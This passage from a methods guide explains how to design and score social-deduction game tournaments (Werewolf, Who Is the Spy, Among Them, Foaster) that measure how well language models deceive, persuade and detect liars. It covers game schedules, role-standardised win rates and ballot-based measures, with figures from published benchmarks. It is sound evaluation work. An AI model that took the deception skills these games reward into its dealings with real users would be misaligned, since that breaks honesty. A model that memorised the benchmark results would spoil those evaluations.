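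The drawback is that each game reveals less about each model. Separating a model's own contribution from those of its partners and opponents requires many games in which both vary. A small tournament can easily produce contradictory results, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 games from their data, they found about two cycles per sample. Samples as large as the full dataset of 31,472 games averaged 0.05 cycles, and the actual results contained none.

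Random seating can also leave gaps in the data. The same team tried to rank pairs of models, counting one pair as beating another when both its members won and both members of the other pair lost. The ranking was inconclusive, and the team points out that 368 of the 756 possible comparisons (48%) never occurred. In 336 of these, the two pairs share a member, and the method excludes such cases by definition. The other 32 were missing from the 420 comparisons that could have occurred. In a tournament of this size, fully random seating should have produced each of them hundreds of times, so the seating was probably less random than it looks. A team that uses this plan should publish how often each model shared a table with every other model, both as a team-mate and as an opponent.

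### A schedule for eight models

Suppose a team wants to compare eight models at Game Arena's version of Werewolf. With one model per side, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, where "A as werewolves against B" and "B as werewolves against A" count separately. At 100 games per ordered pair, the tournament has 5,600 games. Each model plays 700 as the werewolves and 700 as the village, so its win rate in each role has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For a single ordered pair, the margin is about 10 points.

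The cost depends on the number of model calls, each a request for one speech, vote or night action. The first night takes four calls: two werewolf votes, the Seer's check and the Doctor's choice. If someone dies, the seven remaining players speak up to twice and vote once, which takes up to 21 more calls. A game that ends on the second day needs about 44 calls and one that ends on the third about 56, so 50 is a reasonable average. At that average, the tournament takes about 280,000 calls, before any retries. Bidding would raise this total a lot. Under *Werewolf Arena*'s rules, seven players would make up to 78 calls on the first day instead of 21: 56 bids, 8 speeches, 7 votes and 7 end-of-round summaries.

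Random tables need more games because one model controls only part of a side. If both werewolf seats matter equally, replacing one werewolf with a better model raises the werewolves' win rate by half as much as replacing both. Halving the difference quadruples the number of games needed to detect it, so each model must be a werewolf in four times as many games, or 2,800. If each model takes one of the eight seats, it is a werewolf in a quarter of games, so the tournament needs 11,200 games.

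Measuring a model's effect on the village side takes even more games. The model holds one of six seats, so its effect is a sixth as large and it needs 36 times as many games on that side, or 25,200. Each model is on the village side in three quarters of its games, so it has to play 33,600 games in total.

| Plan and purpose | Games | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One model per side, comparing both roles | 5,600 | 280,000 |
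| Random tables, comparing werewolves | 11,200 | 560,000 |
| Random tables, comparing village players | 33,600 | 1,680,000 |

These totals are rough. A Seer probably affects the result more than an ordinary villager does, so comparing models as Seers may take fewer appearances per model, but each model would be the Seer in only one game in eight. Still, the last total is close to the 31,472 games that Game Arena used.

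Testing models against fixed opponents takes far fewer games than pairing every model with every other. With fixed opponents, testing eight models in two roles takes 1,600 games at 100 per model in each role, and a ninth model adds 200. If all the models play each other, with one model per side, a ninth model adds 16 ordered pairs, or 1,600 games at 100 per pair.

A team with a limited budget could start with whole-side play to find large differences, then run random tables with the models it cares most about. It could also save by playing fewer games between badly mismatched models and more between closely matched ones, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest. The published plan should include the rule for reallocating games between pairings.

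### Rotating the roles

If the program assigns roles at random, some models will be werewolves more often than others. To avoid this, the team lists the eight roles in order, gives one to each model, and shifts the list by one place after every game. In this table, W is a werewolf, S the Seer, D the Doctor and V an ordinary villager.

| Game | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 | Model 7 | Model 8 |
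|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W | S | D | V | V | V | V |
| 2 | V | W | W | S | D | V | V | V |
| 3 | V | V | W | W | S | D | V | V |
| 4 | V | V | V | W | W | S | D | V |
| 5 | V | V | V | V | W | W | S | D |
| 6 | D | V | V | V | V | W | W | S |
| 7 | S | D | V | V | V | V | W | W |
| 8 | W | S | D | V | V | V | V | W |

After eight games, every model has been a werewolf twice, the Seer once, the Doctor once and a villager four times. But the werewolves are always neighbours in the list, so Model 1 only partners Model 2 or Model 8. If Model 2 is an excellent werewolf, Model 1 will look better than it is.

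The team can fix this by changing the distance between the two Ws in the starting list. It plays the eight-game rotation twice with the Ws one place apart, twice with them two apart, twice with them three apart, and once with them four apart. In these 56 games, every pair of models is the werewolf team twice. Each model is a werewolf 14 times, the Seer 7 times, the Doctor 7 times and a villager 28 times. Repeating this block 200 times gives the 11,200 games in the schedule above, and repeating it 600 times gives the 33,600.

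The rotation controls only roles, so the program still has to shuffle names and speaking positions separately.

### Mirrored games

In Chameleon, a chameleon with an easy word list has a better chance of winning than one with a hard list, whichever model is playing. A mirrored game replays the same deal with the sides swapped, which removes the luck of the deal from the comparison.

| Game | Deal | Chameleon | Other players |
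|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same word list, secret word, names and speaking order | A | B |
| 2 | Same again | B | A |

If A wins both games, it has beaten B in both roles on the same deal. If the chameleon wins both, the deal probably favoured the chameleon, and the two games are not evidence that either model is better. Swapping roles also cancels the difference in how often each role usually wins, because each model plays the stronger role once.

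Mirrored matches are standard in computer poker. In Game Arena's poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffled the cards for 100 hands in advance, had two models play them, and then had the models swap seats and play the same cards again. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice. Clocktower Radio, a hidden-role tournament, also uses mirrored matches.

Playing both models on the same deal helps more when the deal has a larger effect on who wins. Suppose the chameleon wins 80% of games with easy word lists and 20% with hard ones, and each kind comes up half the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of a single result is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the word list and 0.16 from everything else. Using the same lists for both models removes the 0.09 from the comparison, so 64 mirrored pairs are as informative as 100 pairs with separate lists.

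The saving is much smaller when deals are similar. In Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia, even the advantage of speaking last accounts for only about 1% of the variance in results. Most of the luck comes from what the models happen to say, and mirroring can't remove that because the two games usually diverge after the first few messages. Mirroring is still worth doing because it needs no extra games. If 28 pairs of models play 100 deals twice, the total is still 5,600 games. The players must start each game with an empty memory, or a model that remembers the first game will find the second easier.

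Researchers can't easily swap the sides when eight different models play at a random table. They can instead replay a deal with one model replaced and everything else unchanged. He and colleagues used a similar method to test written strategy advice. For each game, they ran 60 deals with the advice added to one side's prompts and compared the results with those from the same deals without it.

### When a model changes or disappears

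Companies update and withdraw models often enough that organizers of a long tournament should expect it. *MINDGAMES* let teams revise their agents during an open first stage, then froze all the entries and reset their ratings for the final. Organizers can't freeze commercial models this way, but they can request a dated version where the company offers one, record which version answered each call, and repeat a small set of games at intervals to check whether the results have shifted.

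An updated model should enter as a new competitor with an empty record. Combining its games with the old version's would produce a score that describes neither version. To compare the two versions, the team should have the new one play the opponents the old one faced, on the same deals if possible. If the old version is still available, the two should also play each other.

Withdrawals do less damage when the team runs the games in complete blocks. With eight models and one model per side, a block might be one game for each of the 56 ordered pairs. If a model disappears during the fortieth block, the team keeps the 39 complete blocks as its final record for all eight models. It can then finish the fortieth block for the other seven and continue with their 42 ordered pairs. It should rank those seven using only the games they played among themselves, so that no model gains from having played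 a weak opponent before that opponent was withdrawn.

Losing a model partway through is harder to correct for when tables are random, because the missing model was a team-mate as well as an opponent. Removing all its games could discard most of the data, or all of it if every game included every model. If those games are kept, the remaining models will have played in a different mix early on than later. The team should keep the early games, record the date of the change, and check whether the remaining models rank in the same order before and after it.

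Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list these problems among the limitations of Game Arena and warn that losing old models can break up the network of matches that connects the models. If new models play only each other, no chain of results links them to the older ones. The safest precaution is to include two or three open-weight models from the start and have every new model play them. In a tournament with fixed opponents, the team should choose a replacement before the old opponent becomes unavailable and have several tested models play both. A fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every old score, would work only if the new opponent were harder for all models by the same amount, and the team can only find that out from those overlapping games.

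## Win rate by role and how often each model played

A balanced schedule gives every model the same number of games in every role. Many tournaments are unbalanced because the program assigns roles at random, a model is withdrawn halfway, or owners enter their agents at different times. The simplest score, wins divided by games, then depends partly on which roles a model got.

### Three ways to calculate a win rate

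Suppose a model plays n_r games in role r and wins w_r of them. Its role win rate is

p_r = w_r / n_r

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use this fraction to calculate Game Arena's ratings. They don't rank models on wins alone because, in a team game with unequal roles, wins reflect both a model's skill and its luck in the draw.

The pooled win rate ignores roles and divides all wins by all games. If N is the model's total number of games, the pooled rate can also be written as an average of the role win rates:

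pooled win rate = (sum of w_r) / N = sum of (n_r / N) × p_r

In the second form, the weights n_r / N are the model's mix of roles, so the formula weights results differently for two models with different mixes.

The role-standardised win rate replaces those weights with fixed ones:

standardised win rate = sum of q_r × p_r

The weights q_r add up to 1 and are the same for every model. Epidemiologists similarly use the same age weights for both countries when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and a country with few.

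### Two equal models, 40 games each

In Game Arena's Werewolf under standard rules, the majority side wins 73.4% of the time and the deceiver side wins 26.6%. Two hypothetical models, A and B, are equally skilled and win at exactly these rates in each role. Each plays 40 games, but A is a deceiver in 5 of them and B in 15.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Games as deceiver | 5 | 15 |
| Expected wins as deceiver | 1.33 | 3.99 |
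| Games on the majority side | 35 | 25 |
| Expected wins on the majority side | 25.69 | 18.35 |
| Expected pooled win rate | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Standardised win rate (weights 1/4 and 3/4) | 61.7% | 61.7% |

The pooled rates differ by almost 12 points although the models are identical. A model's win rate is 46.8 points lower as a deceiver (26.6% against 73.4%), so each additional game in that role, out of 40, lowers its pooled rate by 1.17 points, and B had ten more such games. Standardising removes the gap whatever the weights. With half the weight on each side, both models would score 50%.

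If roles are assigned at random and a quarter of the seats are deceivers, a model that plays 40 games will be the deceiver in 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. For any one model, the chance of 5 or fewer deceiver games is 4.3%, and the chance of 15 or more is 5.4%. But in a tournament with eight models, there is a little over a 50% chance that at least one model falls in one of these ranges, and in roughly one tournament in ten, both ranges occur. The models with the most and fewest deceiver games typically differ by about eight, which is worth about 9 points in this game.

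The problem shrinks as the game becomes more balanced. If the majority won 56.7% of games, as it did in Game Arena after the rules changed, the same draw would separate A and B by only 3.4 points. The problem also shrinks with more games, because random draws even out. In a short tournament of 40 games with random roles, the draw accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in a model's pooled rate. The rest comes from how the individual games turn out, which standardising does not correct.

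Playing the deceiver more often can also raise a model's pooled win rate. In their six games, He and colleagues found that the minority side was stronger for all ten models in Chameleon and for eight of the ten in both Insider and Werewolf. It was weaker for all ten in Spyfall and for eight in Undercover. An extra turn as the deceiver would therefore tend to raise a model's pooled rate in Chameleon and lower it in Spyfall. When a benchmark adds up wins across several games, these errors may not cancel, because that depends on which model played which role in which game.

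### A published case

*WiS* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had ten models play Who Is the Spy, with one spy and five civilians in each game. The game counts given here are worked out from the paper's published percentages, which fit 150 games in which each model played 90 times and the civilians won 72%. If the spy role had been divided evenly, each model would have been the spy 15 times, but the counts range from 10 to 24.

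The last column below standardises the results with weights of 1/6 for spy and 5/6 for civilian, matching the seats in the game.

| Model | Times as spy | Spy win rate | Civilian win rate | Pooled | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 41.2% | 84.9% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| o1-mini | 10 | 30.0% | 76.3% | 71.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Kimi | 15 | 40.0% | 73.3% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
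| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 22.2% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 21.4% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 | 30.8% | 68.8% | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| ERNIE | 11 | 27.3% | 63.3% | 58.9% | 57.3% |
| Doubao | 13 | 7.7% | 66.2% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24 | 16.7% | 68.2% | 54.4% | 59.6% |

In the bottom two rows, Llama did better than Doubao as both spy and civilian, yet its pooled rate is 3.3 points lower. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because Llama was the spy 24 times and Doubao 13, and spies usually lose. Standardising lifts Llama from last place to eighth. It also puts Qwen ahead of o1-mini, which had the fewest turns as spy.

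Llama won 4 of 24 games as spy and Doubao won 1 of 13. A gap that small could easily be chance, so Llama isn't necessarily the better player. The standardised column is a fairer summary, but it is based on the same small number of games. For example, o1-mini's spy win rate comes from three wins in ten games, and changing the weights can't make it precise.

### Choosing the weights

Weighting each role by its share of seats, as in the last table, gives a model's expected win rate in a randomly assigned seat. This is a natural choice for an overall ranking but a poor one for measuring deception, because five sixths of the weight is on the civilian win rate.

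Giving each side half the weight makes deception count as much as detection. In the Who Is the Spy results, this drops o1-mini from third to fourth and raises Gemini 1.5 Pro from seventh to fifth. It also makes the scores noisier, since half of each score comes from only 10 to 24 games. Scheduling more games in the rarer role would reduce this noise.

A third option gives every named role equal weight. *MINDGAMES* averages a model's win rates across roles this way, then measures how far the win rate in each role is above or below that average. Its Mafia game has two mafiosi, a doctor, a detective and two villagers, so the mafia role gets a quarter of the weight although it fills a third of the seats. Across models, the mafiosi win more often than the other roles, which the organizers take as a sign that the mafia has a built-in advantage. They recommend publishing results by role beside any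 overall figure.

The team should choose its weights before the first game, because choosing them afterwards can decide which of two close models ranks first. A reader who only wants to know which model deceives best can ignore the weights and look at the deceiver win rate and the number of games it is based on.

Standardising also requires each model to play every role at least once, and preferably many times. A model that has never been a deceiver has no deceiver win rate, and using the average of the other models instead would assume that it is average in that role. If the schedule rotates the roles so that each model's mix matches the weights exactly, the pooled and standardised rates are the same.

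### The counts to publish

A tournament should publish at least these participation counts for each model:

| Count | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Games | The pooled win rate |
| Games in each role | Role win rates and the standardised win rate |
| Games against each opponent and with each team-mate | Checking whether a model had an easy or a hard field |
| Voting rounds in which the model was alive | Rates based on votes |
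| Speaking turns | Any measure of how much or how well a model talks |
| Forfeits, its own and its opponents' | Separating wins through play from wins through another model's errors |

The number of games matters most when a leaderboard adds up points. On the public platform that Hu and colleagues built for Who Is the Spy, each agent starts with 100 points and loses one point per game, and the six players then share 12 points, so an average player gains one point per game. An agent that gains half a point per game will have 300 points after 400 games, which ranks it above a stronger agent that gains one and a half points per game but has only 250 points after 100 games. Hu and colleagues intended the rule to encourage participation, and argue that more games also make a result more trustworthy. That is a good reason to require a minimum number of games, as *MINDGAMES* did with 50 for Mafia,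 but not to award points for playing more than the minimum.

The number of games a model plays against each opponent matters because its win rate in a role still depends on who else is playing. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) placed models on a scale from persuasive to compliant and gave them Werewolf roles in several fixed arrangements, with 20 games each. The village won 36 of 40 games (90%) in two arrangements where persuasive models were the werewolves, and 22 of 40 (55%) in two where compliant models were the werewolves, so a villager's win rate would have depended heavily on which arrangement it played in. These were the highest and lowest rates among several arrangements, so the true gap is probably smaller. The models in the village roles also changed, so the result can't show that persuasive models make bad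 werewolves.

The number of voting rounds a model survives is not a score. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried using the survival rate of important roles, such as the Seer and the werewolves, to measure skill, but rejected it because it stayed around 50% for most models and because a player can sometimes help its team most by getting eliminated. The number of rounds survived is still worth publishing as a denominator for rates.

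The dataset that *MINDGAMES* released has no record of players who died before taking a turn, which is why villagers appear in it slightly less often than the rules imply. This may also bias the win rates by role. If the mafia kill the detective on the first night before it acts, the village is left without its best source of information and will probably lose more often. Those games would be missing from the detective's record, so its win rate would look too high. A team can prevent this by counting roles from the original assignments instead of from the players' actions.

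Forfeits had a large effect in the final stage of the same competition. These are the three leading entries among the small open-weight models:

| Entry | Games | Ended by its own forfeit | Ended by an opponent's forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 61 (47%) |
| Tungsten | 132 | 5 | 63 (48%) |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 46 (43%) |

Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game takes 8 to 12. Close to half of each entry's games therefore contained hardly any deception or persuasion. A win rate over the remaining games would measure those skills better, but it would be based on only 60 to 65 games per entry. In Game Arena, a model that keeps failing loses only its turn, so these failures appear only in a separate count of lost turns, not in the total number of games.

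### Among Them

In *Among Them*, Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues (2025) avoided the uneven role draw by design. Eight models played a text game the researchers built on the model of Among Us, with one model per side. Each model played ten games as impostor against each of the eight models, including itself, for a total of 640 games. The impostors won 252 of them (39.4%).

Each model played 80 games on each side, so none benefited from playing the easier role more often. The win-rate denominators still need care because in some games a model played itself. A model can't lose such a game, since one of its two sides always wins.

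Anthropic's Claude Haiku led with 100 wins in 150 games. Ten of those wins came against itself. There are three ways to count them:

| Treatment of the ten self-play games | Haiku's record | Haiku's win rate | Average of all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten games, ten wins | 100 of 150 | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Left out | 90 of 140 | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| Counted once for each side, so ten wins and ten losses | 100 of 160 | 62.5% | 50.0% |

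All three give the same ranking, because every model gets the same ten certain wins. The first is also misleading because it puts the average model's win rate above 50%, and 66.7% would not be comparable with a win rate from a tournament without self-play.

Leaving out self-play games gives the clearest head-to-head record, but there is a good argument for including them in role win rates. With self-play included, every model's impostors face the same eight sets of crewmates. Without it, the best model's impostors are the only ones that never face the best model's crewmates, so that model has slightly easier opponents. The 62.5% in the last row is also Haiku's standardised win rate with the two sides weighted equally.

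Even that figure doesn't show how well Haiku deceives. Its win rates in the two roles have to average 62.5%, which it could reach by winning an ordinary 39.4% of games as impostor and 85.6% as crewmate. It would then be an excellent detective but an unremarkable liar. It could also reach that average by winning 64.4% as impostor and an ordinary 60.6% as crewmate, which would make it an unusually good liar.

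Idziejczak and colleagues also found that larger models had no advantage over smaller ones. Haiku's lead fits this, since Haiku is the smallest model in Anthropic's range. But eight models are very few for a general conclusion about size, and these eight also differ in training and developer. Playing more games would measure each model more precisely but wouldn't add models to the comparison. The finding is good evidence against a large, consistent benefit from size in this game, but weak evidence about whether there is a smaller one.

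### How much a model talks

Participation can also mean how much text a model produces. This may differ greatly between two models with the same number of games and voting rounds, but the model that writes more is not necessarily more persuasive.

*Among Them* (Idziejczak and colleagues) found the opposite pattern. More output tokens, the pieces of words in which models produce text, went with fewer wins (a correlation of −0.070), and so did more phrases that used recognised persuasion techniques (−0.237).

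Exactly half of all sides win, so these correlations can be converted to differences in win rate, which are easier to judge. A side whose token count was one standard deviation above average won about 3.5 percentage points less often, a tiny difference. For persuasive phrases the difference was substantial, at about 12 points.

Neither shows that talking loses games, partly because impostors won 39.4% of games and crewmates 60.6%. Anything impostors do more often than crewmates will therefore be correlated with losing, even if it is harmless. Being the impostor has a correlation of −0.21 with winning. If the amount of talk made no difference within each role, its correlation with winning would be −0.21 multiplied by its correlation with being the impostor. A correlation of 0.33 between tokens and the impostor role would be enough to produce the whole −0.070 correlation between tokens and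 winning.

However, role can't fully explain the link between persuasive phrases and losing. Even if the phrase count depended only on role, the correlation could only reach −0.21, slightly weaker than the reported −0.237. This assumes that the phrase counts cover the same games and sides as the win rates.

The most likely explanation is that players talk more when they are in trouble. An accused player has to answer, and a player close to elimination has good reason to try one argument after another, so the extra talk would be a result of losing. *Time to Talk* (2025), which studied Mafia games between people and a language-model agent, found that the player who sent the most messages in a day phase was especially likely to be voted out. The paper presents this as support for building an agent that neither talks too much nor stays too quiet. But we would see the same pattern if players sent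 more messages because they were already under suspicion.

There is some direct evidence that deceivers explain themselves more. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, three people who didn't know the speakers' roles rated 392 speeches from Chinese Werewolf games for excessive defensive explanation, on a scale from 0 to 3. Ordinary werewolves scored 0.417 points higher than ordinary villagers, after adjustment for the model and the length of the speech. Counts of defensive words showed no difference between the two roles, so a tournament that measures talk by counting listed words could miss behaviour that human readers notice.

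Differences between models may also contribute. If a weak model happens to be wordy, its many losses will make wordiness correlate with losing across the whole tournament, even though making the model speak less might not help it win.

There are also fewer independent observations than there appear to be. The published p-value for tokens, 0.012, is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link. It corresponds to about 1,280 observations, one for each side of each game. The two sides of a game are not independent, so it would be safer to compare them within each game and count each game as one observation.

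### Measuring talk fairly

When players bid for the right to speak, as in *Werewolf Arena*, the number of times a model speaks partly reflects its own choice. It mostly reflects survival in games where everyone speaks once per round. The Chinese Werewolf data come from games of this second kind, which leave players little choice over how often they speak, and the cleaned records contain about 3.1 speeches per ordinary werewolf and 3.0 per ordinary villager. The platform also cuts speeches at 240 characters, and 22% of them were within five characters of that limit, so a model that would otherwise give much longer speeches would look only slightly more talkative than the rest.

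A team that wants to study talk should adjust for how much opportunity each player had to speak, using tokens per speaking turn and speaking turns per round alive. It should then compare winners and losers within the same model and role. Looking only at speeches made before anyone has accused the speaker would remove much of the effect of being under suspicion, but it would also leave out the defences that decide many games.

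An experiment would show more clearly whether longer messages make players lose. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) has a language model rewrite players' Werewolf messages with a different range of vocabulary and grammar. The rewriter must preserve every claim, accusation, reason and vote target, and even how certain the speaker sounds. A team could adapt this method by randomly choosing some players, whatever their role, and having the rewriter lengthen all their messages without adding content. If those players then lost more often than the others, the extra words would be the cause. Persuasive phrases would be harder to test this way because they are often part of the content, so a rewriter can't easily add or remove them without changing the argument.

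## Votes received and other measures taken from the ballots

Ballots give more detail than wins. A win goes to a whole side, and it counts the same whether the werewolf survived the last vote comfortably or by a single ballot. Each ballot has a voter and a target, so it can count for or against an individual model. Ballots also provide more data, since an eight-player game of Werewolf that ends on the second day has only one result but typically produces 12 ballots, seven on the first day and five on the second. They also show near misses. A werewolf that receives three of seven votes survives if a villager receives the other four, but a model that repeatedly comes this close to being voted out is hiding less well than its win rate suggests.

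### Three measures and their chance levels

Researchers mostly use three measures. In the table, n players are alive, m of them are deceivers, and chance means everyone votes at random for someone else.

| Measure | Whose skill it concerns | How to calculate it | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes received per round alive | The target's | Votes against the player ÷ voting rounds in which it was alive | 1 |
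| Share of uninformed players voting for a deceiver | The deceivers' | Majority-side votes for a deceiver ÷ all majority-side votes | m/(n − 1) |
| Vote accuracy | The voter's | A player's votes for a deceiver ÷ all its votes | m/(n − 1) |

The last two use the same ballots, so a villager's vote for a werewolf counts as a success for the model playing the villager and a failure for the model playing the werewolf.

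The chance level of 1 is easy to derive. A player can receive votes from n − 1 others, and each of them picks that player with probability 1/(n − 1), so

expected votes = (n − 1) × 1/(n − 1) = 1

Because the number of players cancels out, a score of 2 always means twice as much suspicion as chance would produce.

Players receive exactly 1 vote each on average, even when they don't vote at random, because n players cast n votes. The models therefore can't all score below 1, and a model's score will improve if a more suspicious-looking model joins the game. If some players abstain, the average falls, and the team should divide each player's votes by the average for that round.

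Deceivers start with a small advantage because they rarely vote for each other. Suppose seven players are alive, two of them werewolves, and everyone votes at random except that the werewolves never vote for each other. A werewolf then receives an average of 5/6 = 0.83 votes, while a villager receives 4/6 from the other villagers and 2/5 from the werewolves, for a total of 1.07. A model that has often played as a werewolf will therefore look slightly less suspicious for that reason alone, so these scores, like win rates, should be separated by role.

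The chance level for accuracy changes a lot during a game. With seven players alive, two of them werewolves, it is 2/6, or 33%. If the village then votes out a villager and loses another at night, two of the five survivors are werewolves and the chance level rises to 2/4, or 50%. If the village votes out a werewolf instead, the chance level falls to 1/4, or 25%. An accuracy of 40% could therefore be above or below chance, so the program should record the chance level of every ballot and average those too.

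### Three votes in one round, or over four

Suppose model P's werewolf receives three votes on the first day and leaves the game. Model Q's werewolf receives one vote on the first day, none on the next two and two on the fourth. Both receive three votes in total, but P averages 3.0 votes per round alive, well above chance, while Q averages 0.75, a little below chance.

To combine several games, a team also has to choose between pooling the rounds and averaging the games' scores. Suppose P survives four rounds of a second game without receiving a vote. Pooling gives three votes in five rounds, or 0.6 per round, while averaging gives (3.0 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Pooling gives more weight to the games in which the player survived, whereas averaging counts a one-round failure as much as a long success. Either is defensible if the team chooses it in advance. Using only first-day votes avoids the choice,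 since everyone who survives the first night faces exactly one round of voting that day.

The maximum number of votes a player can receive is also lower in late rounds. A werewolf can receive at most two votes when three players remain, compared with six when there are seven. Reporting votes as a share of the n − 1 possible with n players fixes this, but makes the chance level depend on the number of players again.

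### SpyGame

In 2023, SpyGame, the Who Is the Spy framework in *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*, used votes to score models. The tested model was always the spy, and three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo were the villagers. Each tested model played 100 games and received three scores. Win is the share of games it won, Round is the average number of rounds it survived, and Voted is the average number of votes it received per round.

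| Spy | Voted | Win | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.31 | 33% | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.47 | 21% | 2.04 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 1.40 | 18% | 2.03 |
| Text-Davinci-002 | 1.49 | 16% | 1.99 |

GPT-4 came first on all three measures, but none of the four spies hid well. Each received more than the one vote per round expected by chance. Their win rates were also below chance, with GPT-4 winning only a third of its games. If the group removed players at random, the spy would survive the first vote with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 2/3, and so win half its games.

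Two more runs of GPT-4 with different random seeds gave Voted scores of 1.22 and 1.28. Chance can therefore move the score by at least 0.09, which is the gap between GPT-4's first run and Text-Davinci-003. All three GPT-4 runs beat every other model, so its first place looks reliable. The order of the other models does not look reliable, and it differs between Win and Voted. Text-Davinci-003 received fewer votes than GPT-3.5-Turbo but also won less often.

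Round is harder to interpret because a four-player game has at most two votes under the published algorithm, so an average of 2.18 can't simply be the number of votes survived. Anyone reusing the measure should first define a round, because the number of rounds is also the denominator of Voted.

The team also tested how models vote without any evidence about roles by making every player output only a row of dots. The first speaker still received 32.5% of the votes and the last 19.6%, or, with four players, 1.30 and 0.78 votes per round. An innocent first speaker who output only dots therefore received about as many votes as GPT-4 did when it was the spy. The order of names on the ballot mattered even more, with half the votes going to the third option and 6.6% to the second. The team shuffled both orders in the main experiment. Without shuffling, one vote per round would not be the right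 chance level for any particular seat.

### Accuracy against chance

He and colleagues print each model's chance level beside its vote accuracy. These are some of their results for the village side in six-player Werewolf:

| Model | Village votes | Accuracy | Chance | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 151 | 77% | 39% | 73% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 149 | 76% | 41% | 72% | 85% |
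| Qwen3-32B | 137 | 63% | 40% | 59% | 74% |
| Gemma3-4B | 137 | 36% | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 125 | 16% | 43% | 20% | 5% |

The stronger models improved from the first day to the second, which the paper attributes to the Seer's inspections and the record of earlier votes. Some of the improvement may come from the chance level, which also differs between days.

Qwen3-1.7B did far worse than chance. The scoring may explain part of this, because a vote for a dead player counts as wrong while the chance level assumes a vote for a living one. But a village can also do worse than chance because the werewolves spend the day arguing for the removal of villagers, and a village that believes them will vote out its own members more often than one that votes at random.

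The village votes include the Seer's, which may rest on an inspection rather than skill at reading other players. Researchers who want to measure detection should count the Seer's vote separately.

A model can vote accurately because it plays the rest of the game badly. In Insider, a group asks questions to find a secret word, and one player who already knows the word has to help without standing out. Qwen3-1.7B cast 75% of its votes for the Insider and GPT-5-mini cast 27%, compared with 25% by chance. He et al. explain that Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to name the word itself, which gave away its identity. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal who the Insider was.

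### Foaster's "manipulation success"

Foaster, a Werewolf benchmark with seven models, measures who leaves the game rather than individual ballots. Each game has two werewolves and four villagers, including a Seer and a Witch. One model plays the werewolves and another plays the village. The Witch has one potion that saves the werewolves' target and one that kills. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes.

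When the model plays the werewolves, "manipulation success" is the share of days on which the village votes out a villager instead of a werewolf.

| Werewolves | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS | 14% | 0% |

Foaster's page gives no chance level, but one can be calculated from the rules. If the Witch saves the first night's target, four of the six players alive on Day 1 are villagers, so a random vote would remove a villager 67% of the time. If the target dies, three of the remaining five are villagers, and the figure is 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% is therefore no better than chance, and the five models below it did worse. The average over all seven models is 50%, so the villages found a werewolf on Day 1 in about half of the games,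 compared with 33–40% by chance.

Drawing a name from a hat is a lenient standard because werewolves vote too. If both werewolves vote for the same villager, every villager votes at random, and a coin toss breaks ties, the vote removes a villager about 86% of the time, whether five or six players are alive. This rises to about 96% if one of the werewolves is the mayor and can break ties. Foaster says GPT-5 almost always wins the election for mayor when it is a werewolf, so its 93% is roughly what two coordinated werewolves would achieve against villagers who had learned nothing from the discussion.

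GPT-5's 93% is still impressive, because the other models' werewolves also had two votes and the villages they faced did much better than random. But a confused village would have made most of those mistakes unaided, so the 93% is not the share of villages that GPT-5 talked into a mistake. The sample is also small, since each pair of models played ten games and each model therefore played the werewolves in only about 30. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 98% for GPT-5 and 42% to 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

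### Which games have a second day

Foaster considers GPT-5's second 93%, for Day 2, more remarkable than the first, because by then the village has more evidence and the werewolves have to keep up their story. This interpretation depends on which games reach Day 2, and the page gives two different rules for when a game ends. In one passage the werewolves win once they outnumber the villagers, and in another they win once the numbers are equal.

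The transcripts fit the first version better. In one game, a GPT-5 mayor opens Day 2 by counting two werewolves and two villagers, and play continues. GPT-5's figures also fit the first version. Under the equal-numbers rule, a mistake on Day 1 would nearly always end the game before Day 2, so GPT-5 would have reached Day 2 in only a few games, but a figure of 93% requires about 14.

If the werewolves have to outnumber the villagers, and the Witch never uses the killing potion, these are the routes to Day 2:

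| First night | Day 1 vote removes | Second night | Werewolves v villagers on Day 2 | Random draw removes a villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witch saves the target | Villager | Villager dies | 2 v 2 | 50% |
| Witch saves the target | Werewolf | Villager dies | 1 v 3 | 75% |
| Villager dies | Villager | Witch saves the target | 2 v 2 | 50% |
| Villager dies | Villager | Villager dies | Werewolves have already won | – |
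| Villager dies | Werewolf | Witch saves the target | 1 v 3 | 75% |
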